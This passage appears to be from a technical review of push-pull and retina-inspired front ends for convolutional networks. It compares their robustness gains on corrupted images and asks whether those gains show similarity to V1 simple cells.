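Another group of networks borrows push-pull inhibition, the arrangement that the push-pull CORF model uses for contour detection. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that ordinary convolutions lack cross-orientation suppression and response saturation. Their replacement for the first layer computes

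$$P=\max(0,\;k*I)-\alpha\,\max(0,\;-k_{\uparrow h}*I)$$

where $I$ is the image, $k$ is a learned filter, $*$ means sliding the filter over the image, and $k_{\uparrow h}$ is the same filter enlarged $h$ times. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the inhibition. In their main tests $\alpha$ was 1 and $h$ was 2.

As in the push-pull CORF model, the subtraction helps only if a noisy patch can excite both filters at once, which the enlargement makes possible. For example, an edge might produce a push response of 5 and a pull response of 0, while a noisy patch produces 2 from each. Subtracting the pull response from the push response then leaves 5 for the edge and 0 for the noisy patch.

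On CIFAR-10, a large residual network with this push-pull layer was 95.9% accurate on clean images, against 96.1% for the ordinary version. With Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was about 7% of the brightness range, the push-pull version was 63.2% accurate and the ordinary one 48.6%. The benefit disappeared for the noisiest images in CIFAR-100, and one of four small networks for handwritten digits did no better with the layer.

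The push-pull layer doesn't add the two properties that Strisciuglio and colleagues say convolutions lack. Doubling the contrast still doubles the response, and a mask at right angles still barely changes the response of a filter with a few clear stripes. The layer can make a network more robust, but it doesn't bring the network's units closer to simple cells on either test.

Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, redesigned the layer. Their pull filter has the opposite polarity but the same size, and an averaging step spreads its response over a wider area. They tested it on corrupted ImageNet images against the older push-pull layer and against two methods that blur signals inside the network to prevent artefacts when it samples fewer positions:

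| Change to ResNet50 | Average reduction in error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Older push-pull layer | 0.4% |
| New push-pull layer | 3.3% to 3.4% |
| Blurring after widely spaced filters | 3.8% |
| Blurring before the nonlinearity | 6.2% |

These reductions are relative, so a 3.3% reduction would lower an error rate of 60% to about 58%. The older layer's large gains on small, noisy pictures almost disappear here, and plain blurring does better than either version of push-pull. But the blurring methods alter more layers of the network, and combining the new push-pull layer with the second blurring method improved robustness further.

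On CIFAR-10, the new layer helped mostly with high-frequency damage such as pixel noise, where errors fell by 6% to 7%. It did not consistently improve results for low-frequency damage such as fog and changes in contrast. When Bennabhaktula and colleagues let training set the inhibition strength, most values ended up close to zero. They describe the resulting filters as similar to the original push filters or to band-pass filters, which keep a middle range of frequencies. This suggests the layer helps largely by changing the frequencies that reach later layers.

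### What the robustness gains can tell us

Front ends that don't model V1 at all can help just as much. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed model of the retina and LGN. It adjusts to local brightness, applies centre-surround filters and, in one of its pathways, divides the result by local contrast, so it has the saturation that VOneNet's simple cells lack. They measured its effect on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures:

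| Front end | Relative gain with ResNet18 | Relative gain with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and LGN model | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The retina and LGN model helped more than the V1 model did, even though its fixed stage has no oriented filters. Combining the two helped most, so they probably protect against partly different kinds of damage. Both slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. How much the V1 model helped also depended heavily on the network behind it, which would be surprising if the gain depended only on how well the front end imitated V1.

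More recent results make robustness look even less specific to V1. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports that a fixed filter based on connections in the retina makes several networks more resistant to attacks. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports that a training method based on human development improves performance on distorted images without using any in training.

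*ConwayNet* (2026) describes lateral inhibition based on the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. This inhibition raised the accuracy of shallow convolutional networks on noisy images by more than 10 points on every dataset tested, and the accuracy of a wide residual network by less than 10. Nobody proposes the Game of Life as a model of cortex, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that a front end works like V1. The amount of training also matters. In one of the paper's comparisons, a plain network kept becoming more robust as it trained, while the network with lateral inhibition did not.

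The interventions show that ordinary first layers and V1-like front ends are not interchangeable. But these front ends only approximate V1, so a difference between VOneNet and ResNet50 isn't necessarily a difference between simple cells and ResNet50.

To support a claim about simple cells, an experiment would have to add a simple-cell property that the filters lack, hold the noise, frequencies and number of channels fixed, and compare the new units with recordings. Work on divisive normalisation does part of this. Piper and colleagues report that adding it to a V1 front end improved both robustness and the match to V1 responses. The better match is more relevant to comparing filters with cells, because the noise in VOneNet changed robustness greatly but hardly affected the match to V1.
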